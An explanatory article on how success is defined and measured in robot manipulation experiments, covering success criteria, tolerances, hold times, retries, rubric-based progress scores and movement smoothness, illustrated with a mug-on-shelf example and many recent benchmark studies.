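# Measuring success and dexterity in robot manipulation

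## Why physical tasks have no answer key

Robot manipulation means changing the position, orientation or state of objects by physical contact, such as picking up a mug, plugging in a cable or folding a shirt. People measure how well robots do this to compare systems, to find out whether a change to a system helped, and to decide whether a robot is ready for a kitchen or a factory. Most of these systems now use a trained *policy*, a program that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of the arm and hand. Recently, some engineers have used a general language model as the policy. Engineers can't tell by inspecting a trained policy what it will do with an unfamiliar mug, so they have to run it and watch.

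Robot manipulation experiments usually report a *success rate*, the share of attempts that succeeded. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) call it the dominant metric in robot learning, but complain that papers commonly report it with little or no information on how many attempts there were, how each one began or what counted as success. These omissions matter more because physical tasks, unlike crosswords, have no answer key. There are separate reasons for this, and each calls for a different remedy.

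### One trial, from set-up to reset

Suppose a robot arm is given the instruction "put the mug on the shelf". An *evaluator*, the person running the test, places a mug on a table within the arm's reach and checks the cameras and lights. The *initial conditions* are the objects, their positions, the lighting and the camera views at this moment. The evaluator starts the policy, and the arm moves until the policy stops or the time runs out. This is one *trial*, also called a rollout or episode. The evaluator then compares what is on the shelf with a *success criterion* (the stated condition for a success) and records the result. For the *reset*, the evaluator returns the mug to the table, perhaps a few centimetres from where it stood before, and the next trial begins. Fourteen successes in twenty trials make a success rate of 70%.

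*AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that runs this loop with almost no human help, states the evaluation problem formally. A policy π(a | o, l) yields an action a for an observation o and an instruction l. A task is a function T: S → {0, 1} that maps each possible state of the world to failure or success. Each trial starts from a state drawn from a distribution ρ(s), which for the mug covers all the places and angles at which the evaluator might set it down. The evaluator wants to know the probability that T equals 1 at the end of a trial when π controls the robot, and the observed 14 out of 20 is an estimate of that probability.

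Each part of this definition takes work on a laboratory bench. Someone has to supply T, determine which state the world ended up in, and repeatedly produce new starting states from the same ρ.

### What a checker gives programmers and mathematicians

For code, most of that work is done before the test begins. A unit test is a small program that runs a piece of software and compares the result with the expected one. SWE-bench is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with scoring rules) made up of real problem reports from open-source software projects, and each task has two groups of tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that the first group must go from failing to passing, which indicates that the edit to the code solved the problem, and the second must keep passing, which indicates that the edit broke nothing else.

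Mathematics has a stricter way to check answers. In the proof language Lean, a small core program called the kernel checks that a proof establishes a formally written statement. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of mathematical conjectures, describes an accepted proof as "definitive rather than evidence".

Both kinds of checker work from an exact specification and can examine the whole output, since a program or a proof is only text. Checks are easy to repeat, and the same input gets the same result, apart from the occasional test that depends on timing or a network. They do require work in advance. The AI researcher Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that once someone has written an answer key or a good set of test cases, anyone can quickly check any number of solutions. This advance work mostly does not carry over to the mug.

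### Five things missing from the mug task

**The instruction does not fully specify the goal.** Telling a robot to put a mug "on the shelf" does not settle whether the mug must stand upright, how close to the edge it may be, or whether it may lean against a book. *PROVE* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the similar example of putting an object in a cabinet, where the instruction does not specify the target region, the tolerance or what has to support the object. The paper examines RoboCasa365, a benchmark of simulated kitchens that scores trials with *predicates*, true-or-false tests computed from the state of the scene. In one trial, the robot had to place a mug under a coffee dispenser. The predicates required the mug to be near the dispenser and the gripper to be away from it, and the trial passed. Human reviewers failed it because the mug was lying on its side. Across 6,500 trials,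 the predicates agreed with human judgement only 69.09% of the time.

A simulator holds the exact position of every object, so bad sensing cannot explain much of that gap. The main cause is that the programmed conditions did not match what people take the instructions to mean. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports both wrong passes and wrong failures. One check for "place object on stand" recorded a success while the object, a computer mouse, was still in the gripper 21 cm above the stand, because the code tested only horizontal distance and whether the gripper had received a command to open. Another check failed a robot that had picked up two bottles as instructed, because the code also required the bottles to be at the centre of the table, which the instruction did not mention.

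**Someone has to sense the final state.** Outside a simulator, no variable stores the position of a mug. Camera images, joint angles and sometimes touch readings each give partial evidence of the final state. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) notes that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass, friction or contact with other things uncertain. This problem is common enough that *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) labels each camera view of a trial as giving sufficient, partial or insufficient evidence to judge the task.

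This is a small problem for a mug and a person standing next to the shelf, but it grows when the outcome leaves little trace. *RUIBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents operate robots, used a language model to judge success from the last camera images. On 23 tasks, the judge confirmed more than 95% of the true completions. On six others, including playing a tune and identifying an acid, the outcome was hard to see in a final frame, and the judge rejected many successful attempts. Washing the mug would raise the same problem; as Gao and colleagues put it, "cleanliness needs its own observable criterion".

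**Nobody can restore the scene exactly.** A programmer can run a test a thousand times on identical data, but an evaluator who puts a mug back on its pencil mark will still leave the handle a degree or two off, and the sunlight will have changed. Kress-Gazit and colleagues hold that exact repetition is impossible on physical hardware. In one case they report, a shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from four starting arrangements. After a reorganisation of the laboratory, it succeeded in 0 of 8 trials from the same arrangements. Eight trials are few, but a policy that still worked 65% of the time would fail eight in a row only about twice in ten thousand tries. Something in the room other than the starting arrangements had changed and affected the policy's performance.

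A single success with the mug is therefore weak evidence about the next attempt, whereas a proof that passes the kernel once will pass it again.

**How a robot performs a task matters as well as the result.** A robot arm may leave a mug upright on the shelf but drop it once and knock a glass to the floor on the way. For *RoboGrade*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues (2026) annotated about 2,300 recordings of real robots from 23 sources using a language model, with partial human review of its labels. Of the successful executions, 38.9% involved a harmful event such as a collision or a spill, a repeated attempt at some step, or both. Several of the sources exist specifically to collect robot failures, so the percentage doesn't represent robots in general, but it shows how often a "success" label can hide such problems.

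In the definition above, T is a function of a state of the world, and evaluators normally apply it to the final state. Such a function cannot detect a collision that leaves no mark, however carefully it is written. To account for how the robot performs the task, the criterion has to cover the whole trial, and the evaluator needs evidence from the whole trial too.

Every trial uses up time and equipment. Zhou and colleagues report that evaluating one well-known policy took more than 100 hours of human labour, and a failed trial can break the mug or the gripper. These limits make success harder to measure, though no harder to define, because evaluators can't run enough trials to average out noise. With ten thousand trials, small differences in lighting and placement would average out, but with twenty they still affect the result.

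### Physical tasks that do have a key

Some physical outcomes are about as checkable as code. The *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* of He, Laufer and colleagues (2026) is a set of boards that imitate factory and data-centre work. On one board, small connectors light up when the electrical connection is good. On another, a gearbox assembly earns a point if the bolts are too tight to turn by hand. For scooping and pouring, Kress-Gazit and colleagues list the weight of the material transferred as one measure that researchers have used. At a robot competition described in *Transferability Through Cooperative Competitions* (2026), an electronic task board recorded which milestones each robot reached.

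In all these cases, the designers did Wei's advance work in hardware by building the success criterion into the object. This settles both what counts as success and how to detect it. A scale under the shelf could do the same for the mug, but it would show the same weight if the mug were lying on its side.

The instruments do little to reduce the other difficulties. At the competition, referees still had to reset and reposition the board for every trial. For their cable task, He et al. require the cable to sit fully in its port "without damaging or compromising the connection of any other cable". A light on one connector cannot confirm that the other cables are unaffected. So even in about the most favourable setting a physical task can have, judging success partly depends on what happened around the goal, and people must still set up each repetition by hand.

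### Digital tasks that lack one

The comparison so far has made code and mathematics look better than they are. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder relative of the benchmark described above, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some tests required details that the task description never gave, and others checked so little that incomplete solutions passed. Song and colleagues found the same two errors in the robot checks.

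How a task is done matters in software too. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an AI evaluation organisation, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 code changes written by AI models from 2024 and 2025. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests, and poor code quality was one of the reasons. The human standard was also unsteady, as the maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written changes they reviewed, all of which the projects had actually accepted.

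In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) stress that even a proof checker, Lean's kernel, certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement. People have to check by other means whether that statement says what the original problem meant. For instance, subtracting 3 from 2 in Lean's natural numbers gives 0, so a careless translation can change the problem without anyone noticing. In five widely used benchmarks and their variants, the audit found 398 defects that a machine could certify.

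An essay has no answer key. Readers disagree about what makes one good, and Wei observes that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. If a task is fuzzier when success is harder to define precisely, writing an essay is fuzzier than putting a mug on a shelf.

### What remains of the contrast

The claim that success is fuzzier for robots is therefore too broad. Vague or mistaken criteria are a problem in all kinds of evaluation, and checking whether a plug lights a lamp is a better criterion than most essays have. Physical tasks differ because graders can't go back to the result itself after the trial. Ten graders can read the same essay, and if the grading scheme turns out to be bad, others can apply a better one next year. By then, a mug that a robot placed on a shelf has been moved, and graders have only video from whatever angles the cameras happened to capture.

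In a simulator, the scorer can read the exact state at every step, so trials can be rescored when a success check turns out to be faulty. Song and colleagues repaired such checks and scored the same trials with the old and new versions. The verdict changed in up to 9.1% of a policy's trials. With physical trials, an evaluator who learns months later that the criterion ignored mugs lying on their sides can rescore them only if the recordings show enough. Otherwise, the evaluator has to either rerun the trials in a room that has changed slightly or keep the old number.

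This also means that a score like 70% combines three things that have to be kept separate: whether the robot did the task, how skilfully it did it, and how far the measurement can be trusted. Suppose one robot gets a mug onto the shelf nine times in ten by pinning it against the wall and dragging it upwards. Another turns the mug neatly in its fingers and sets it down by the handle, but drops it one time in three. The first robot succeeds more often, but the second may well be more skilful. If each robot had ten trials, on different days, and the scorer was the engineer who built the first one, there is also reason to doubt the results, and better performance by either robot would not remove it.

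## Task success: deciding whether the job was done

People who watch the same trial can disagree about whether the robot did the task. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe a trial in which three of them watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink. The ice went in, but the robot then hesitated while lowering the cup, moved it around above the table for a few seconds, put it down and tipped it over. Two of the three thought the trial was a failure, and the third thought it was a success.

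The researchers had watched the same robot but disagreed about how much of the episode belonged to the task. If the criterion is "The robot poured the ice into the sink", the third researcher was right. The paper recommends a longer criterion, in which the robot picks up the cup, pours all the ice cubes into the sink and puts the cup back on the table "without tipping it over". The trial failed by that standard. The robot's hesitation doesn't affect the result because the criterion doesn't mention it, but an ice cube left stuck in the cup would count as a failure because the robot must pour out all of them.

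If the criterion is vague, an evaluator who hopes one policy will win may be more lenient when that policy tips a cup, without noticing. Kress-Gazit and colleagues therefore want the person who designed the behaviour to write the criterion before the trials, and somebody else to apply it. Gaps in the wording are easier to spot when the scorer doesn't already know what the designer meant.

Even the longer version has gaps. A cup might stand for two seconds and then topple, or the robot might take an hour.

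### The parts of a criterion

A complete success criterion specifies an end state, a tolerance around it, how long the state must last, a time limit, what ends the trial, and which events make the trial a failure regardless of how it ends.

A success check usually has to cover more than an object's final position. *RobotWorld* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated tasks for AI agents that operate robots, includes one in which a white mug has to go near the centre of a table. The mug must also touch the table and the gripper must have let go, since otherwise a mug held just above the right spot could pass. Extra conditions can also cause failures that a reader might not expect. A bowl-stacking task in another simulated benchmark, RoboDojo, requires both arms to return close to where they started. In one trial the bowls were upright and properly stacked, but the trial failed because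 the arms had not gone back.

That case comes from Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026), in *SPECOLA*, a tool for checking what simulated robots did against written rules. They also show how much a tolerance can matter. In one task from LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark, the robot has to put two mugs on two plates, with each mug's centre less than 30 mm horizontally from the plate's centre. The policy VLA-Adapter succeeded in 50 of 50 trials, and Physical Intelligence's π0.5 succeeded in 45. In π0.5's five failures, both mugs were resting on their plates and the placement was within 4 mm of the threshold. Most people would read the instruction as counting those trials as successes, which would give both policies 50 of 50.

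Researchers can check whether their conclusions depend on a tolerance by saving the state of the scene at the end of each simulated trial and judging the same states again under other tolerances. When *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) applied this check, the reported improvement remained significant at every object tolerance from 4 cm down to 1 cm. The check requires no new trials, but it can't show what the robot would have done if it had been aiming for the tighter target.

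Benchmarks differ most sharply in how long the end state must last. *OpenRUA* (2026) checks the scene at every simulation step and counts a trial as a success if any one step satisfies the goal, even if the robot undoes its work afterwards. *Embodied Playground* (2026) requires the final state to satisfy the goal and, for many tasks, to stay stable for half a second or a second. A robot that puts a mug on a shelf and then knocks it off would pass under *OpenRUA*'s rule but fail under *Embodied Playground*'s.

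To see how often this happens, Mensah and Kress-Gazit let a policy called OpenVLA-OFT run for one more second after each of 47 successful trials on the two-mug task. The goal stayed true for the whole second in only 16 of them. The other 31 weren't necessarily failures, since the robot might have finished properly a moment later, but the benchmark had recorded success too early to tell. In one trial, the gripper was still holding a mug when the mug touched the plate, and then lifted it 26.5 mm.

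The software also has to enforce a hold requirement. The evaluator program in *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (2026) contained a 300-step hold, but another part of the code stopped each trial at the first step that met the goal. All 173 successes by systems with a high-level AI agent were therefore judged on a single step. In one, a block meant to be stored in a drawer was still falling at about 1.66 metres per second.

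A longer time limit gives the robot more chances to finish the task, but also more chances to undo its work. *MotorMind* (2026), which uses general vision-language models to control a robot, reports 66.7% success with 300 or 450 seconds per trial, 50% with 900 seconds and 60% with an hour. Some of the difference may be chance, but the extra time doesn't seem to have helped. The rule for ending a trial matters for the same reason. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compares stopping simulated trials at the first success with running them for a fixed number of steps, and finds that policies sometimes succeed and then undo the result before the trial ends.

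Some events should fail a trial regardless of the result. In *TORL-VLA* (2026), each task has a list of failure events, and any one of them fails the trial even if a person could have rescued the task. A criterion can also explicitly allow certain events. In one test by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, the robot had to put an energy bar on a wooden tray, and the report states that collisions with other items did not count as failures. Readers therefore know that the success rates of 65% and 70% don't measure how well the robot avoided collisions.

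### What 113 studies count as success

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 learning-based methods for multi-fingered robot hands. Abuelsamen reports that 98 of them have a stated success criterion and that no two of these criteria are the same. Only 70 methods have a stated number of trials behind a reported rate. Some of the others were not run on a physical robot, but the number of trials is also missing for 19 of the 89 that were.

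Some of this variety is harmless, because a criterion for turning a cube shouldn't match one for handing over a bottle. The variety is a bigger problem when the task is nominally the same. Grasping is the largest group in the survey, with 58 papers, and success usually means lifting an object and holding it for a while. One paper requires the object to stay 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds. Another, in simulation, requires half a second. If an object slips out of the fingers over five seconds, the grasp would fail the first criterion and meet the second.

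Success criteria are more consistent in papers on turning an object within the hand. In 2018 OpenAI counted a cube as correctly turned when its orientation was within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of the target. Later papers have kept that tolerance or tightened it, in one case to 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees). Their scores still aren't comparable, because the trials end in different ways. *Visual Dexterity*, for example, measures the error when the controller predicts that it has reached the goal and stops. Abuelsamen objects that this makes the policy "a judge of its own trial".

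When a trial requires the controller to stop the object at the target angle, the controller has to recognise that the object has arrived, and it fails if it stops at the wrong angle. If the trial instead ends as soon as the object reaches the target, a cube that is only swinging through that angle can count as a success.

The figure of 98 criteria is also less reassuring than it looks. Abuelsamen's first pass found 79, and a second look at the notes found 19 more. Of those 19, eleven were rubrics (fixed lists of questions about a trial) or other forms of staged credit, five were judgements by eye against a description of the task, two borrowed a benchmark's definition, and only one gave a numerical threshold. The choice of threshold can matter a great deal. The DexTrack paper reports each success rate under two sets of thresholds, and the two rates for the same trials can differ by nearly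 twenty percentage points.

### Rules over time that a computer can check

A predicate can be written as a quantity that must not be negative. If a mug must be within 30 mm of a plate's centre, the quantity is 30 minus the distance in millimetres. A predicate describes a single instant, but much of a success criterion is about time.

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for rules about measurements that change over time. It combines predicates using "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", along with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", each of which can apply over a given time interval. For example, "the mug must stay on the plate for one second" becomes "always, during the past second, the mug is on the plate".

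Kress-Gazit and colleagues apply the language to a robot arm that pushes a bowl of fake fruit across a table. They want the arm not to touch the table while it pushes. Two signals are available: the height z of the end of the arm, calculated from its joint angles, and a contact reading, which is about 20 when the arm touches nothing and above 500 when it touches something. The rule is

always (if contact > 100, then z > 0.25).

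The rule requires the end of the arm to be high enough whenever the arm is in contact. One low reading during contact breaks the rule for the whole trial.

The language also gives a *robustness score*, which measures how far a trial was from breaking or satisfying a rule. A predicate's score is its margin. The score of "A and B" is the smaller of the two scores, the score of "A or B" is the larger, and the score of "always A" is A's smallest score over time. "If A, then B" means "not A, or B", so the bowl rule's score at each moment is the larger of 100 − contact and z − 0.25.

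If the arm never touches the bowl, the contact reading stays at 20 and the score is 100 − 20 = 80. If it pushes the bowl with a contact reading of 500 and a height of 0.27, the two numbers are −400 and 0.02, so the score is 0.02, a narrow pass. If the height falls to 0.24 during the push, the score becomes −0.01 and the trial breaks the rule.

The six policies in the study produced this pattern, with some trials scoring around 80 and the others close to 0. But the trials around 80 were the ones in which the robot never touched the bowl. One policy missed the bowl nine times and satisfied the rule each time. A rule about what must not happen must therefore be combined with a goal, such as "eventually the bowl is in the target area". A higher score also does not always mean a better push, because the scores mix units. A score of 80 is a margin on a contact sensor, while 0.02 is a margin in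 height.

Rules that account for time are most useful when a simple limit is too crude. In a LIBERO task, the robot turns on a stove and puts a moka pot on it. Mensah and Kress-Gazit checked successful trials against a contact-force limit of 140 newtons, based on a technical specification for robots that work alongside people. OpenVLA-OFT exceeded the limit in 42 of 49 successes and π0.5 in 47 of 50, always while pressing the stove button. Most of these peaks were brief. The researchers then wrote a rule that allowed a force between 140 and 280 newtons if it fell below 140 again within half a second. OpenVLA-OFT broke this rule in 15 of its successes and π0.5 in 12.

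Automatic success checks need measurements that may be unavailable on a physical robot. A common compromise is to use measured criteria in simulation and human judgment on the physical robot, as in *World Models for Learning Dexterous Hand-Object Interactions from Human Videos* (2025). In simulation, a successful grasp requires the robot's wrist to be within 20 cm of the object and the gripper to touch it for about a second. On the physical robot, a person checks by eye whether the gripper is holding the object securely.

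### Successes before the robot moved

A computer can apply a success rule correctly and still produce a misleading score. Kshirsagar and Rypkema (2026), in *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price*, tested policies on a simulated task in which a robot arm has 15 seconds to pick up a box and place it inside a circle on a table. In five of the 200 starting scenes, the box was directly above the goal, so the benchmark recorded a success after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had done anything meaningful.

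The same five scenes counted as successes in every evaluation the researchers kept, regardless of the policy, so a policy that did nothing would have scored 2.5%. This mattered because the policies were weak; it would hardly matter for one that succeeds 90% of the time. Of the three policies that ever succeeded, the worst scored 2.6% without the five scenes and 5% with them. Six other evaluations had no real successes but would each have shown 2.5%.

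Kshirsagar and Rypkema excluded any success recorded in under a second and watched recordings of all the remaining successes. The cut-off works well here because the false successes came so early. A more general safeguard is to check that the goal is not already met when the trial starts, and to run a policy that does nothing before testing any others. Watching only the successes can't reveal trials wrongly scored as failures, such as the five in which the mugs were on their plates.

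### Hard cases

A robot can achieve the right result and still damage the object. In *DexSkin* (Wistreich, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a robot had to pick up blueberries and move them without crushing them. The original policy left 20% of the berries fully intact, and further training that penalised high pressure on the fingers raised this to 60%. Each figure comes from 20 trials. A success criterion based only on whether the berry arrived would not show this improvement.

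Whether a crushed berry counts as a failure depends on what the berry is for, but evaluators have to decide this before the trials. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026) includes a task where the robot lifts a piece of jelly, returns it and lets go, and any damage makes the trial a failure. That condition seems right for anything fragile, but for a steel bolt it would add work for the evaluator and change few results.

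**Success after several retries.** A policy that grasps an object correctly on half its attempts has an 87.5% success rate if the time limit allows three independent attempts. Gao and colleagues point out that a 90% success rate with retries is not the same as 90% on the first attempt. The difference can be large in practice. In *MolmoSpaces*, the policy π0 averaged 4.63 grasp-and-release transitions before it successfully picked something up, though the median was 3.

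Retries are often worth allowing, because a robot that notices and corrects a mistake is more useful than one that gives up, although a second squeeze may damage a fragile object such as a blueberry. *EgoRecovery* (2026), which studies recovery from failure, lets a robot try again if the top cube falls off a stack, but fails the trial if the robot moves the bottom cube from its original position. The finished stack must stay up for three seconds. Reporting the number of attempts alongside the success rate lets a reader judge both first-try performance and recovery.

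**Success just after the time limit.** If the limit is 60 seconds and the robot finishes at 61, the trial is a failure. Making an exception would mean choosing the limit after seeing the result. But the evaluator can record when the robot reached the goal in each trial, as in *OpenRUA*, so readers can see how much the limit affected the results.

Short time windows inside a criterion can cause the same problem less visibly. *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory* (2026) describes a simulated task in which one gripper passes a cube to another. The benchmark's check was loose, so the researchers added a stricter one that required the receiving gripper to hold the cube alone for half a second soon after the first recorded success, usually within a two-second window. In 183 trials, one controller passed the benchmark's check but failed the stricter one. The gripper was still holding the cube ten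 seconds later in 120 of those trials, so most of the recorded failures were handovers that took too long for the window.

If the task is to lift a hammer and hold it for 20 seconds, a robot can succeed by gripping the head, even though that grasp is useless for driving a nail. The evaluator can require the robot to hold the handle or to hit a nail. Hitting a nail is closer to the real purpose, but the robot might then fail because of a bad swing after a good grasp.

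Researchers have not agreed on how to decide whether a robot has completed a task. Abuelsamen counts 45 papers on using tools or grasping objects for a purpose, with success criteria that range from never dropping the object to a four-point rubric. Only one criterion in the survey is a mechanical threshold, which requires the hand to hold a tool's joint past a set angle.

### A criterion for the mug

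We can now turn the instruction "put the mug on the shelf" into success criteria that an evaluator could apply. The numbers below are reasonable for an ordinary mug, but another laboratory might choose different ones.

| Part | Rule for the mug task |
|---|---|
| Start | The mug is empty and upright on the table. The gripper is empty. Two glasses stand on the shelf. |
| End state | The mug stands upright on its base on the shelf and touches nothing else. |
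| Tolerance | The whole base is behind a strip of tape 2 cm from the front edge. The handle may point in any direction. |
| Time limit | The robot has 60 seconds from the moment the evaluator starts the policy. |
| End of trial | The trial ends when the policy signals that it has finished or the time runs out. The evaluator then stops the arm. |
| Hold | The end state lasts for three seconds after the arm stops. |
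| Retries | The robot may try again within the time limit. The evaluator records the number of grasps. |
| Immediate failure | The robot drops the mug, damages it or knocks over a glass, or a person touches anything in the scene. |

This settles most of the cases above. A policy that does nothing scores zero. A trial fails if the mug ends up on its side or is still in the gripper when the arm stops. If the robot puts the mug on the shelf after 20 seconds and knocks it off after 40, the early success doesn't count.

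These rules don't settle every case. Every robot releases a mug from some small height, so the evaluator has to decide when a release becomes a drop. A hairline crack may go unnoticed. If the mug touches the back panel, the evaluator has to decide whether the panel is part of the shelf. More rules could cover these cases, but the evaluator would then have a longer list to apply in every trial.

A mug also meets the criterion if it blocks both glasses or its handle faces the wall, though its owner might not be satisfied with either result. The robot that pins the mug against the wall and drags it upwards still succeeds if it leaves the mug standing clear of the wall and breaks nothing. To distinguish it from a robot that places the mug neatly, the evaluator has to measure how the robot moved.

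## Partial progress, quality of motion and speed

A yes-or-no score gives zero both to a robot that never finds the mug and to one that carries it to the shelf but lets go a second too early. It also gives the same score to a quick, clean placement and to one that succeeds after a minute of fumbling.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues show how much this can matter in a pancake-flipping task. Two robot arms each pick up a spatula, then the right arm flips the pancake and the left arm lifts it onto a plate. The researchers trained three policies on the same human demonstrations. During each trial, the evaluator filled in a rubric of yes-or-no questions.

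| Question | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right arm picked up its spatula? | 18 of 18 | 17 of 17 | 23 of 23 |
| Left arm picked up its spatula? | 18 of 18 | 17 of 17 | 23 of 23 |
| Robot flipped the pancake? | 18 of 18 | 16 of 17 | 23 of 23 |
| Robot picked up the pancake? | 15 of 18 | 12 of 17 | 5 of 23 |
| Whole task succeeded? | 15 of 18 | 11 of 17 | 4 of 23 |
| Robot collided with anything? | 0 of 18 | 2 of 17 | 0 of 23 |

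Policy C picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time, but its success rate was 17%, so anyone choosing by success rate would drop it. Eighteen of its 19 failures happened when it tried to lift the pancake, and it usually finished the task when it managed that step. An engineer can see from the rubric that lifting is the step to work on.

Rubrics are also useful when success rates are nearly equal. In the energy-bar test from the same study, the two policies differed by one success. Six of the first policy's seven failures were bad grasps, in which it missed the bar or dropped it early. The second policy picked up the bar in all 20 trials but failed six times afterwards, when it moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. The two policies need different fixes, and a user might well prefer one kind of failure to the other.

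A rubric adds fairly little work on a physical robot, because an evaluator has to stand beside the robot anyway. The robotics company XDOF does something similar at a larger scale in its Ember-0 test, described in 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). Six two-armed workstations run 480 trials in a day, 30 for each of 16 tasks, and people label the sub-steps, failed grasps and collisions. Models failed all 143 valid attempts at one task, spreading out a T-shirt, before OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in November 2026. Sub-step labels can show whether the later attempts got any closer than the earlier ones, which success rates alone can't.

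### Turning milestones into a number

The simplest *progress score* is the number of milestones a robot reached divided by the number the evaluator set. If a task has M milestones and the robot reaches mᵢ of them in trial i, the average over N trials is

progress = (1/N) × Σ (mᵢ / M).

Some evaluators multiply this score by 100, or give some milestones more points than others. On a physical robot, a person has to watch the trial or a recording of it to assign the score. In a simulator, a program can check each milestone with a predicate.

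The rubric for the pancake task has five milestones: picking up each of the two spatulas, the flip, the lift and the finished plate. Policy A gets a progress score of 93%, policy B 86% and policy C 68%. Policy C looks much better at 68% than at 17%, but nobody has established that picking up a spatula is a fifth of serving a pancake. On the same trials, policy C's score falls to 60% if the two spatulas count as one milestone, and to 46% if they don't count at all.

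Kress-Gazit and colleagues write that policy C can consistently do more than half the task. This is true if each step counts equally, but it is less convincing if the lift is the hard part. A flipped pancake that is still in the pan is also less than half as useful to someone waiting for breakfast as one they can eat.

Competition organizers also have to choose how much partial progress is worth. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Scoring Guidance* sets points for a contest in which robots assemble parts. A screw that has gone in crooked and won't turn earns nothing. A properly started screw earns 2 points if a person can still advance it by hand, and the same if it is further in but a washer still fits under its head. These are good physical tests because two referees using the same washer will rarely disagree. But giving both screws equal points is a judgment about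 what matters, and neither screw might be useful to a factory.

The choice of weights sometimes does not affect which policy ranks higher. Policy A did at least as well as the other two on every pancake milestone, so no set of positive weights can put it behind them. Policy C beat policy B only on the flip, by 100% to 94%, and would overtake B overall only if the flip were worth about eight times as much as lifting and serving combined. If evaluators publish the count for each milestone, readers can check this themselves and apply other weights.

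*HyperSim* (Dong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports three rates side by side instead of weighting them. The robot must move an object, such as a red plug, from a deep bin to a neighbouring one. The first rate is the share of trials in which the gripper reaches the right position just before contact. The second is the share that succeed on the first attempt, and the third is the share that succeed within three attempts. A large drop from the first rate to the second points to trouble with the grasp or the transfer, while a large rise from the second to the third means that the robot often recovers from its mistakes.

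The evaluator needs a rule for when one attempt ends and another begins, for instance each time the gripper closes and opens again.

### How 60% on one task became 97% overall

Partial credit can make a headline figure confusing. In November 2026 Robocurve, a start-up that builds robot evaluations, reported a result of 97% over 120 trials of six tasks. On one of those tasks, putting the cap on a pen, the robot succeeded in 60% of 20 trials.

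These numbers can't both be ordinary success rates. A 60% success rate over 20 trials is 12 successes. Even if the robot succeeded in all of the other 100 trials, the total would be 112 out of 120, or 93.3%. Averaging the six tasks' success rates gives the same maximum.

Partial credit is the most likely explanation. A score of 97% over 120 trials is 116.4 points. If the other five tasks were perfect, the eight failed pen-capping trials must have earned the remaining 4.4 points, an average of 0.55 each. That would be a reasonable score for a robot that picks up the pen and the cap and brings them together but can't push the cap on. Unequal task weights or a stricter success criterion for the 60% figure could also explain it.

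If the explanation is partial credit, 97% is a correctly calculated average progress score. A reader who took it to mean that the robot finishes 97 jobs in 100 would overestimate its success rate, by 37 percentage points in the case of pens.

A pass-or-fail total is easier to interpret, but it can also hide poor performance on one task. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) reports 30 trials on each of eight tasks for robot programs developed with Anthropic's model. If the 19 failures were spread as evenly as possible, every task would have a success rate of at least 90%. If they were all on one task, that task's rate would be 37%. The overall success rate is 92.1% in both cases, so readers need the counts for each task as well as the total.

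Defenders of progress scores mostly reply that evaluators should publish them next to the success rate. This seems right, because different people need the two numbers. Someone deciding whether to buy a robot mainly wants to know how often it finishes the job. A developer whose policies all have a 0% success rate on T-shirts needs to know which one gets furthest, and progress scores can also distinguish policies in fewer trials. If only one number fits in a headline, the success rate is the safer choice, because people will assume any percentage is a success rate. 量子位 gives GPT-6.2 Astra's Ember-0 result as 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, and explains that this is the equally weighted average of 16 task success rates. A similar explanation would have prevented the Robocurve puzzle.

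### Measuring how the robot moved

A robot that places a mug neatly and one that wobbles over the shelf first can reach the same milestones. To tell them apart, Kress-Gazit and colleagues use *spectral arc length*, which measures how smooth a movement is.

The calculation starts with the speed of the robot's hand over time. A Fourier transform splits this speed curve into slow and fast components, and the result is a second curve, the spectrum, which shows how strong each frequency is. A reach that speeds up once and slows down once has a spectrum that falls away simply. Stops, starts and wobbles add bumps to the spectrum, so the line is longer. The score is the length of that line with a minus sign:

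SPARC = −∫₀^ωc √[ (1/ωc)² + (dV/dω)² ] dω

Here V is the strength of the spectrum at frequency ω, divided by its strength at frequency zero, and ωc is a cut-off above which the calculation ignores the signal. Because of these scalings, the score depends on the shape of the movement and very little on its size. The best possible value is about −1.4, and more negative values mean jerkier motion.

In the bowl-pushing test, one policy's smoothness scores for the movement before contact ranged from −2.72 to −11.13. The trials with the highest and lowest scores both succeeded. In the smoother trial, the arm touched the bowl almost at once and finished the task in 4 seconds. In the other, it moved back and forth above the bowl and took 15 seconds. A success rate does not distinguish between the two trials.

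Spectral arc length is easy to measure, because the robot can calculate the speed of its hand from joint angles that it already records, without a camera or a judge. But joint angles contain no information about the object, so an arm that crushes a blueberry can still score well for smoothness. The measure also suits reaching better than other kinds of movement, so the researchers applied it only to the approach and left out trials in which the arm missed the bowl.

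Leaving out failed trials can bias a comparison of smoothness. For the energy bar, the researchers compared only successful trials and found that the second policy moved more smoothly. The policies had 13 and 14 successes, so the comparison is probably fair. But if one policy succeeds only from easy starting positions, its successful trials will look smooth because they were easy. Comparing trials from starting positions where both policies succeeded would remove much of this bias.

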